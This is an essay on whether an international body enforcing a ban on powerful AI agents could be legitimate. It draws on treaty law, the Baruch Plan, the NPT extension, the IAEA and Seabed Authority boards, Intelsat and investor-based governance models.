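Consent answers Darwall's objection that a financial expert has no right to give a woman orders, however good his advice. If she makes him trustee of her pension and signs away the right to early withdrawals, he has the right to refuse them, even when she is sure she knows better.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call a reason to follow a rule content-independent if it holds whether or not one thinks the rule is good. Someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has such a reason to follow each of them. Enforcers would need states to have reasons of this kind, because enforcers would often act on secret intelligence or before all the evidence was in. A government that complied only when convinced by the evidence would be little easier to police than one that had never agreed to be bound.

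Consent also lets states authorise the same enforcers for different reasons. Japan might agree because it fears a rogue agent, and Brazil because it wants the chips that come with membership. But an agreement authorises the enforcers only if the parties gave their consent freely, knew roughly what they were agreeing to, and had the right to speak for the people it would bind. Critics challenge state consent on all three points.

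### What treaty law allows

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. Article 35 requires the state to accept them expressly and in writing. If the United States and China signed a treaty against AI agents, Nigeria would have no duty under it without accepting that duty in writing.

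Article 38 leaves one way around this rule, because a treaty's content can become customary law. If nearly every state came to treat the ban as law, it could bind even a state that had never signed the treaty, although lawyers usually treat a state as exempt if it objected from the start and kept objecting. Custom takes time to form, and it would probably create a duty to control agents but not establish who may enforce it.

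In its first case, the International Court of Justice separated a state's duty to prevent harm from other states' right to enforce that duty. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission. The court held Albania responsible because no state may knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states, and it did not base this duty on any treaty Albania had signed. But it held that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, and it warned that a right to intervene in this way would in practice belong to the most powerful states. A country that sheltered a dangerous agent might likewise be breaking the law without giving its neighbours a right to come in and remove the agent.

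Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state signed it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. A state that discovers fraud or an error in a treaty can lose its right to challenge the treaty by carrying on as if it were valid, but Article 45 does not apply this rule to coercion. If a tier won signatures by threatening airstrikes, a signatory could repudiate the treaty decades later.

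Article 52 probably doesn't cover economic threats. While governments were drafting the convention, nineteen states, mostly African, Asian and Latin American, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference left the article unchanged and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. The legal standard for consent is therefore low, and a treaty that a poor country signed to avoid losing its supply of chips would probably be valid.

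### How the Security Council binds everyone

Defenders of the consent doctrine can explain why the UN Security Council can bind states that oppose its decisions. Every member agreed to carry out those decisions when it joined, under Article 25 of the Charter, and under Article 103 that obligation prevails over any other treaty. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in resolution 1718 after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

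The Council had mostly used this power against individual countries in particular crises, but on 28 April 2004 it used it to make general law. Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure dangerous materials and control their export. Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network had recently shown the need for such laws. A Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the network, and Malaysia had no law suited to stopping such exports until 2010.

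A treaty might have taken a decade to negotiate and would have bound only the states that signed it. The permanent members instead spent months drafting a resolution among themselves before showing it to the ten elected members. In an open debate six days before the vote, India objected to the Council acting as a legislature. Pakistan, then an elected member, had similar doubts but voted for the resolution after its sponsors changed the text. The final version left each government to choose its own laws, and more than 180 states have since reported to the committee that oversees it. That is a good result for a rule most states had no vote on, although reporting is much easier than securing a laboratory.

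Krisch (2013), a scholar of international law, finds the same pattern well beyond the Council. Small groups of states increasingly make decisions outside the formal treaty process because they can act faster, and they partly make up for the missing consent by consulting the states they left out. The open debate on resolution 1540 was this kind of consultation, in which India could object but could not stop the vote.

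The Council could pass a resolution like resolution 1540 on AI agents if no permanent member used its veto. But that resolution told governments to control private groups, which most of them wanted to do anyway. A resolution creating an enforcer tier would take agents away from governments and let only the tier's members have them. Saying that Kenya consented to this by joining the UN in 1963 stretches the meaning of consent a long way.

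*The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky, 1999) distinguishes specific consent, which a state gives to a particular rule, from general consent, which it gives to a body that will make rules later. General consent justifies less as the body's rules move away from what states had in mind when they joined, a weakness Bodansky identified in environmental law as authority moved from national governments to international bodies. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) argues that governments have readily accepted many international organisations because each had a narrow, technical job, like a government department, and that this comparison no longer holds once their decisions affect other areas of policy. A tier that began by inspecting data centres and ended by deciding how armies, banks and power grids may use AI would have outgrown its mandate in this way.

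Negotiators can limit the problem by specifying what a body may decide without fresh consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every party. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority lower a computing threshold but require each state's agreement before enforcers could ban a new kind of system.

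### Whose consent is it?

Buchanan (2004), in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, rejects this approach, arguing that the legitimacy of international law depends on justice and that the consent of states cannot provide it. He and Keohane gave more detailed reasons in 2006. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their own people's rights, so it is hard to see how their consent could bind those people. Weak states often have no real choice about consenting. Any country may stay out of the World Trade Organization, but Buchanan and Keohane observe that it has to belong to take a proper part in the world economy.

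The natural fix is to count only the consent of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane think even this is not enough on its own, but they make it part of a broader standard. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), who critically assesses their proposal in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, summarizes it as requiring, among other things, the continuing consent of democratic states and respect for basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution's goals and get them revised.

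An AI tier could not work in practice without China's agreement, but under this standard that agreement would add nothing to the tier's right to rule. New Zealand's agreement would add something to that right but almost nothing to enforcement. Critics may count this odd result against the standard, but it shows that a founding treaty needs signatures both to give the tier a right to rule and to make enforcement work.

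Buchanan and Keohane also designed their standard for institutions that generally do not use coercion themselves. They argue that theories of state authority, which concern a body entitled to force people to obey, are too demanding for such institutions. An enforcer tier that could disable a foreign data centre would be more like a state, so it would need a stronger justification than the trade organisation does.

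Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues by contrast that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. Probably few people would object if an unauthorised navy rescued people from a sinking ferry. But enforcing a permanent ban is more like governing than rescuing, and some legitimacy may not be enough for enforcers who claim a monopoly on powerful agents.

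### Paying states to agree

A state gives better consent when it gets something for what it gives up. The quality of its consent also depends heavily on what would happen if it refused. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose Kenya now buys AI chips on the open market. A proposal to share medical AI services that Kenya could not have built, in return for its signature, is an offer, while a proposal to cut off its chips unless it signs is a threat. Most real proposals would include both, and negotiators would argue about what Kenya had been entitled to without the deal.

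The Montreal Protocol also combined them. Its parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which put pressure on them to join. China and India still refused, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund for this purpose. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member has since joined. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

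China and India were holdouts, and their refusal had a price that the others could afford. This may not be true of agents. A holdout can normally keep only itself out of a treaty, and the other states can go ahead. But if one uncontrolled agent could endanger everyone, the other states cannot protect themselves without it, and each government has a reason to sign last and charge the most. Unanimity is also unlikely simply because there are so many states. If 193 governments each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all would agree would be

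0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14.

Consent would then give about one chance in seven of a complete ban, even with governments that were almost certain to say yes.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under an international authority failed because one state refused. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

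Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. He also rejected any change to the veto.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. The United States would keep its bombs during a transition of uncertain length, and would permanently keep the knowledge of how to build them. Foreigners would inspect and manage an important part of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union also expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it in the new authority, as they regularly did at the UN. And Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, which his scientists tested in August 1949.

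Baruch had a point about the veto, because a rule does not protect anyone from the strongest states if they can suspend it whenever they break it. But the Soviet Union faced Bodansky's problem in an extreme form. It could consent once, and then a majority it did not trust would make every later decision, including whether to punish it. The commission approved the plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because a plan to control atomic energy everywhere could not work without the Soviet Union.

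That autumn the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control even at the risk of war. A treaty won by threatening war would be void under what is now Article 52, and the state forced to sign would have been the most likely to cheat. But the Soviet refusal led to an arms race, and anyone who thinks the world survived it by luck will not want to let one government block control of AI in the same way. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms. If he would not have, requiring his consent meant having no international control.

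### The renewal date that went in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty got much further because it required less. It also included a rare provision for the parties to decide later how long it would last. Several states without nuclear weapons, including Italy, had resisted a permanent commitment not to acquire them. Article X therefore required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, at which a majority of the parties would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods.

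The five nuclear-weapon states wanted it extended for good. Some others, including Indonesia, preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would be a chance to ask what the five had done about disarmament. The conference met in New York in April and May 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, once it was clear that a majority was in favour. In return the states without weapons got a set of promises:

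- a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996
- early negotiations to stop the production of material for bombs
- "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals
- a stronger review of the treaty every five years
- a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction

The record since then is poor. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiations on bomb material have not produced a treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by well over half since 1995, but none of the five has given up its weapons.

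States without nuclear weapons still bring up the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, repeatedly says that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five recognized nuclear powers to keep their arsenals indefinitely. Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in 2013 over the failure to create a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and more than 70 have joined it. Any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but only North Korea has done so, because leaving would put most countries in more danger than staying.

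When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons kept the right to leave but gave up future votes on extending it. Very few governments can credibly threaten to leave. The vote had worked, because for 25 years the five nuclear-weapon states knew they would need a majority to extend the treaty. This is the best evidence for asking states for their consent repeatedly.

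A renewal date has a serious drawback for AI, because the ban could lapse during a dispute. Negotiators could avoid this by making the ban permanent and letting only the enforcers' mandate expire. Excluded states could then refuse to renew the mandate without also voting to allow uncontrolled agents. But somebody would still have to enforce the ban until states agreed on a successor, and the existing enforcers would have a strong reason to argue that nobody else could do it.

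### States that stay out of the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft gives states no such date, and its agreement would last indefinitely. Every three years the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would invite all parties to a review conference. But only the Council could adopt amendments, and it could ignore any that other parties recommended. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment usually does not bind a party that rejects it, but treaties may set this rule aside, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. By signing, Indonesia would consent to any amendments the two governments later agreed on.

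Leaving would be harder than under the nuclear treaty. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could then face force if there was credible evidence it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing to North Korea, and their argument is fair, since a state could otherwise use its membership to build up chips and then leave. But if a state must disarm before it can withdraw its consent, that consent is close to irrevocable.

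States that never joined would have duties in practice, if not in law. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would sell them other advanced chips only with the approval of the agreement's technical body. A non-party could still rent computing power in a member's data centre, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop this too. Parties could spy on non-parties and share what they learned. If they found credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, they could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site.

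The draft requires these attacks to be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and stop when the danger has passed, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But only parties could use the agreement's dispute procedure, so a non-party whose harmless data centre had been bombed by mistake would have to complain elsewhere. If the United States or China had bombed it, that country could also veto the Council's finding.

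States generally need no one's consent to refuse to sell chips, though their trade obligations may limit them. To justify strikes, however, Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and governments have long disputed how far it covers attacks that have not happened yet. The parties would also promise one another not to treat these strikes as aggression. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that promise could not take away a non-party's right to call them aggression or to defend itself.

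The draft threatens force against states that build superintelligence, not states that refuse to sign, which may keep it from being void under Article 52. That distinction would be harder to maintain in a real negotiation. If American officials told a government that its new data centre looked suspicious and that joining would clear up the misunderstanding, a court might well find that the government had signed under threat.

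Scher and colleagues describe access to chips without fear of attack as an incentive to join. By Nozick's test it is largely a threat, since most countries can already buy chips and don't expect anyone to bomb their data centres. They would answer that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction changes what any country is entitled to, and that nobody has a right to put everyone else in that danger. If that estimate is right, it is a strong reason to stop a reckless project by force, but a much weaker reason for two governments to write the rules for everyone who isn't running one.

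### Asking people as well as governments

Public approval is the remaining way to repair state consent, because it does not depend on governments that may not speak for their people. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under control, and there was "strong public buy-in".

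The statement does not define the last phrase. An opinion poll would be cheap, but people's answers depend heavily on the wording, and few respondents would know much about the subject. A referendum is a firmer kind of approval, and Swiss voters have twice used one to decide whether to take on the obligations of the UN Charter. Three quarters of them rejected joining the UN in 1986, but 54.6 per cent voted in favour in March 2002. The 2002 proposal also needed a majority of the cantons, which it won by only twelve to eleven.

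A worldwide vote could copy the double majority by requiring approval from most voters and most countries. This would stop a few populous countries from deciding for everyone, but it would not help people whose governments do not hold free votes. "Strong" also suggests more than 50 per cent, so negotiators would have to choose a figure. The Swiss vote of 2002 would have failed under a two-thirds threshold.

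Scher and colleagues quote the statement but leave its public clause out of their draft. They suggest lifting the ban once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, so governments could add a public vote. But under the current draft, the United States and China could lift the ban together without asking anyone else.

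The clause requires public approval before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before governments impose a ban or choose its enforcers. Its supporters can defend this difference by arguing that people can reverse a mistaken ban, but perhaps not a mistaken superintelligence. That defence works for a ban that covers everyone, but if the enforcers kept powerful agents of their own and went on improving them, those agents might eventually become superintelligent. Under the statement, the enforcers would then need public approval too.

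## The case for a mixed body that must meet several standards

Supporters of a mixed standard argue that enforcers should have to pass several tests, because an institution can be properly authorized and still do harm, or do good without any authorization. The best-developed version is Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 standard. It calls for the continuing consent of democratic states, sets three conditions on what an institution does, and requires enough openness for outsiders to judge whether the institution meets those conditions.

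### Why consent and world democracy both fall short

Some defenders of state consent admit that many governments don't speak for their people, but still value the requirement because it stops strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that requiring every state's consent would also give every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states are the majority in international institutions, and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those institutions. That reply is less convincing for an enforcer tier, where weak states would have few seats and the powerful members would have agents.

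The consent of democracies alone doesn't meet these standards either. Voters choose a government, the government instructs a delegate, and the delegate sits on a body whose staff make most of the decisions. This leaves voters with almost no influence. Elected governments also answer to their own citizens, and democracies tend to be rich, so an institution that answered only to democracies might neglect the world's poorest people.

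Buchanan and Keohane strongly presume that an institution without the consent of democratic states is illegitimate. A few democracies may still stay out, as Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002. A democracy fighting an unjust war could not make a body illegitimate by objecting to its attempts to stop the war.

They also reject the demand that everyone in the world have an equal say, at least for now. No world institution exists that could give people one. A federation of existing states would give power to many governments that have no mandate. There is also no world public that regularly debates common questions, and no worldwide equivalent of the free press and the checks on officials that protect minorities in a good democracy.

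Supporters of the representation criterion could answer that one worldwide vote on banning agents would need much less than this. But people would also have to choose the enforcers and supervise them for years, which would need most of the missing machinery.

### Three conditions and a way to check them

Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice. Buchanan and Keohane measure this by the least disputed human rights, which include physical security, freedom from slavery and forced work, and enough to live on. They keep the standard low because people disagree about what global justice requires, and they expect to raise it as agreement grows.

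Comparative benefit requires the institution to provide something people could not otherwise get. The institution fails this standard if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome.

Institutional integrity requires an institution's conduct to roughly match its own rules and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's procedures for accountability.

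Outsiders would find it hard to check these conditions because insiders know more. Buchanan and Keohane suggest checking the institution's openness instead. Outsiders can presume that an institution is illegitimate if it keeps refusing to release the information they need, just as a buyer who isn't allowed to take a used car to a mechanic can reasonably assume that something is wrong with it.

Institutions need to be open to more than their existing overseers. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to give public reasons for their important decisions, and to let outsiders dispute who the overseers should be and what standards they should apply. Campaign groups, journalists and researchers would each hold some of the evidence, and officials would have a reason to behave because they could not predict when someone would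 combine it.

### An imagined tier, condition by condition

Suppose that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya hold AI agents under a treaty that forbids anyone else to have them. These members can cut off chip supplies and disable data centres abroad. All parties to the treaty vote every five years on whether to renew the members' mandate.

The five-yearly vote fits the consent-of-democracies standard well, since Buchanan and Keohane mention periodic reaffirmation as one way to keep consent current. If Mexico and Indonesia voted against renewal and most other democracies voted for it, the tier would probably pass, though Buchanan and Keohane give no threshold. The Swiss example is less helpful here because Switzerland could stay out of the UN without much effect on its own affairs, while Mexico would remain under the ban however it voted.

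**Minimal moral acceptability.** A ban on agents violates no basic rights, but enforcing it might. Disabling a data centre that also ran hospitals or food deliveries could kill people. One such mistake would not breach this condition, which concerns persistent injustice, but repeated mistakes would. A member might also use its agents, on which the treaty gave it a monopoly, to hunt down dissidents. The tier would share the blame if it had no way of taking the agents away.

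**Comparative benefit.** The tier should be compared with the best feasible alternative, which might be a ban that also bound the enforcers and relied on Drexler's defensive services. The tier would pass only if those services could not do the job as well. Nobody can settle this technical question yet, and once the tier existed, its members would hold most of the evidence. They would therefore need to let outsiders test services against agents and publish the results.

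**Institutional integrity.** The tier would fail this standard if its members quietly gave agents to their allies or went easy on one another. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably defeat its goals. If China or the United States could veto a finding that it had misused its agents, the tier would fail this standard from the start.

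The tier would be weakest on openness. Buchanan and Keohane set a very strong presumption in its favour, with exceptions. The members could reasonably hide how their agents work and how they find forbidden ones. They could hardly justify hiding how often they shut something down, why, and how often they were wrong. Outside watchdogs would also have less evidence than they do in environmental policy, where a campaign group can test the water in a river. Few people outside the tier could examine an agent even if the members let them.

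If outsiders can't tell what an enforcer tier's agents are doing, they can't judge its integrity or its benefits, and democracies would be guessing when they decide whether to renew its mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) finds a similar problem with a hypothetical superintelligent AI that has limited powers to govern. Checks that work independently in ordinary institutions begin to fail together, because they all rely on people being able to oversee the system. An enforcer tier run by humans is an easier case, but the same thing could happen to a lesser degree.

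Buchanan and Keohane treat their three conditions as "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the better its claim to rule. They accept an institution that fails one or two if there is no feasible alternative, life without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. Rost's test requires a system to meet all six of its conditions, including accountability and the ability of the governed to shut the system down.

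Rost's rule is safer for a tier that would use force. Members who believed that a rogue agent could kill everyone could excuse almost any failure by saying that the alternative was grim. But Rost admits that existing institutions do not perfectly satisfy all of his conditions, so founders who applied his rule strictly might never have a tier. They could instead strictly require basic rights and outside scrutiny of enforcement, and weigh everything else.

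### Two kinds of seat at the IAEA

Buchanan and Keohane's standard applies to the institution as a whole, but most mixed bodies award some seats on one ground and some on another. The IAEA's Board of Governors has done this since 1957.

Under Article VI of the IAEA statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials", which are chiefly uranium. The statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area that has none of the ten. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects 22 more, most of them by area. In practice 13 governments hold designated seats. Each of the 35 governors has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions.

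The designated seats were meant to bring in the countries with the technology and the uranium, and the elected ones to give everybody else a voice. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's seats based on the agency's archives, shows that the founders struggled to balance the two. At the 1956 talks, Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, claimed its place "as a right". Egypt said that countries claiming superiority should have to prove it. India warned that a few industrial states would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

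The mix kept the main suppliers on the Board and allowed it to act. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council. Brazil, Egypt and India voted in favour, along with all five recognised nuclear powers. That gave the decision more weight than a vote of the nuclear powers alone, although Iran kept enriching uranium. The Board found Iran in breach again in June 2025, but by only 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions.

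The mix did much worse at representation, especially for Africa. South Africa's white minority government held a designated seat as the most advanced state in the area of Africa and the Middle East, though it could hardly speak for most Africans. According to Mayhew, some governments believed they had a gentlemen's agreement to give the area two elected seats as well, but in 1957 it won only one, which went to Egypt. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to guarantee the area more seats, but elected no African state at the same meeting. Britain then proposed inviting two African countries to attend without a vote, which critics called "second-class membership". Ghana and Tunisia accepted. In 1977 the Board gave Egypt the designated seat held by South Africa, which was by then secretly working on a nuclear bomb.

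The Board has also never settled how to combine its criteria. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for allocating seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group began work on the test for designated seats in 1995, and by 1997 it largely agreed on which criteria should count but could not agree on how to weight them. Founders of an AI tier who wanted seats based on chips, safety and population would also have to decide how to combine those criteria, with more at stake.

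Governments have found it nearly impossible to enlarge the Board since then. In 1999 they approved an increase to 43 seats, but it takes effect only if two thirds of the members accept it, and that number rises as more states join. By 2025, 68 members had accepted it and 120 were needed. The amendment also requires a list assigning every country to an area, approved by 90 per cent of those voting, and nobody has produced one. One obstacle is that Arab governments refused to have Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement.

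A state that belongs to no area cannot stand for election, and the existing groups do not have to admit anyone. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for more than thirty years to join one. It got into the Far East group only after announcing in 2025 that it would compete with the Philippines for a seat. Twelve states were still without an area in September 2026.

### Chambers that can block at the Seabed Authority

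The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its Council has 36 members in five groups, as set out in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1994 agreement that revised it.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals, with places for the world's largest economy in 1994 and the largest in Eastern Europe |
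| Investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land, including at least two developing countries |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing countries that are, for example, landlocked, islands or very poor |
| Regions | 18 | Chosen to balance the whole Council geographically |

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block them. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two groups together form a fourth. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want.

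By contrast, a mining plan recommended by the Authority's technical commission goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. The votes of two of the four investors would normally be enough to save a plan.

These protections were meant to attract the industrial countries, above all the United States. The Reagan administration had refused to sign the 1982 convention, partly because it thought the United States would have too little influence over decisions. The 1994 changes worked for Germany, Japan, France and Britain, which all joined within three years. The United States signed the new agreement but never ratified it, so it cannot sit on the Council, and other states fill all four of the consumers' seats. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. A government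 that could mine alone had less need of a generous seat, and the same would be true of a government that could build agents alone.

The Council has also struggled to write rules for commercial mining, which must be adopted by consensus. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, used a clause that gave the Council two years to finish them, but it had still not done so by the summer of 2025. The delay suited governments that want no seabed mining, but an enforcer tier that could not agree on what counts as an agent would have little to enforce.

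### Giving customers and investors a part

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite network, gave votes to its customers. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history and recommends it as one possible model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The philosopher William MacAskill has also drawn on it in his plan for AI.

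Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within a country, so calls to Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5. On fourteen important kinds of decision, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. For budgets, contracts and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it.

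An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Congress had provided for the company in 1962. Telephone and other communications carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The arrangement was meant to produce a working system quickly under American leadership, and it did. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The other members accepted the terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent, ended COMSAT's management after a transition and created an assembly with one vote per country. Member governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competitors took much of its business and the end of the Cold War removed a main reason for American support.

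Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up control it has promised to give up. But satellites were easier to share than agents would be. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small rival in 1971, which did little harm, but a rival programme of agents might do a lot. Basing votes on use would also give excluded states no votes, since they would not be allowed to use agents.

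Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would give investors a role instead. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments all over the world buy shares. The host keeps the power to block dangerous products but promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, so that other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. A cap would stop any one foreign country from buying more than perhaps 20 per cent of the shares.

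In Bostrom's single-company version, governments could hold back the company's competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. This would be a mild form of denial, although Bostrom does not propose an enforcer tier.

His argument is largely about incentives. Courts have protected property for centuries, so property rights may outlast an institution that governments create in a hurry. Rivals who own part of a company have less reason to race against it or attack it. The model is also close to how AI companies already work, so it could start soon.

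The obvious objection is that ownership is not the same as representation. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he compares this with what he considers the realistic alternative, an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who are not American. He gives such a project a Gini score of 0.96, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. He adds that charities and national funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

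Bostrom's comparison with a national project is fair, but 0.9 is still extremely unequal, and it measures the distribution of shares rather than votes. He suggests classes of share with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, with the most powerful going to founders and other key parties. The figures are illustrative, and he would prefer votes to be widely spread. But if a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and about 0.1 per cent of the profits.

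National funds would do little to equalise share ownership between countries. Norway, with fewer than six million people, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares through its oil fund. Kenya has about ten times as many people and no comparable fund.

The objection is stronger still for a company with the power to enforce a ban. Shareholders who dislike how a company behaves can sell their shares, but a country cannot opt out of the company's power to shut down its data centres. Shareholders would also gain whenever the enforcers treated a competitor as a danger.

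A body that mixed governments with investors would have to satisfy both. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities that must accept an institution's authority. Investors would probably expect secure property and a return, while excluded states would expect equal treatment. If enforcers had to destroy a company's valuable model to keep everyone safe, they could not meet both expectations.

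### What mixing costs

Adding requirements lets more people block action, which can be disastrous in an emergency. From 1993, NATO aircraft could strike targets in Bosnia only if both NATO and the UN agreed, an arrangement known as the dual key. The UN had good reason to want a say, because its peacekeepers were exposed to reprisals. But in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces attacked the UN "safe area" of Srebrenica, the Dutch peacekeepers' requests for air support stalled in the UN's chain of command. Aircraft dropped a few bombs on the afternoon the town fell. The attackers then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Within weeks, the UN had moved its key from civilian officials to its military commander, and NATO began a much larger air campaign.

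Drafters can reduce this danger by setting a default for when members disagree, as the seabed rule on mining plans does. An AI tier could let a single member suspend a running agent, and keep the suspension in force until most chambers voted to lift it. Bombing a data centre could require a majority in every chamber. Reversible action would then be easier to take than irreversible action. But a member could still abuse its power by repeatedly suspending a rival's systems.

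Mixed bodies also make it harder to assign blame. After Srebrenica, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the UN was immune from the families' claims. In 2019 it held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the damages over about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. If an enforcer tier disabled the wrong data centre, the states that supplied the intelligence, the chamber that approved the action and the company that ran the agent could each blame the others. Publishing votes and naming a single responsible official for each operation would help, though members with secrets to protect would resist both.

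Finally, membership criteria can hide a deal about which countries get seats. The 1994 seabed agreement set aside a seat for the country with the world's largest economy that year, which was the United States, without naming it. The original IAEA statute had seats for uranium producers and listed the four countries that could hold them. Until 1990 the Board designated the nine "most advanced" members, and the number became ten to make room for China. A treaty that gave AI seats to "the two states with the most computing power in 2026" would likewise select specific countries while appearing to state a principle.

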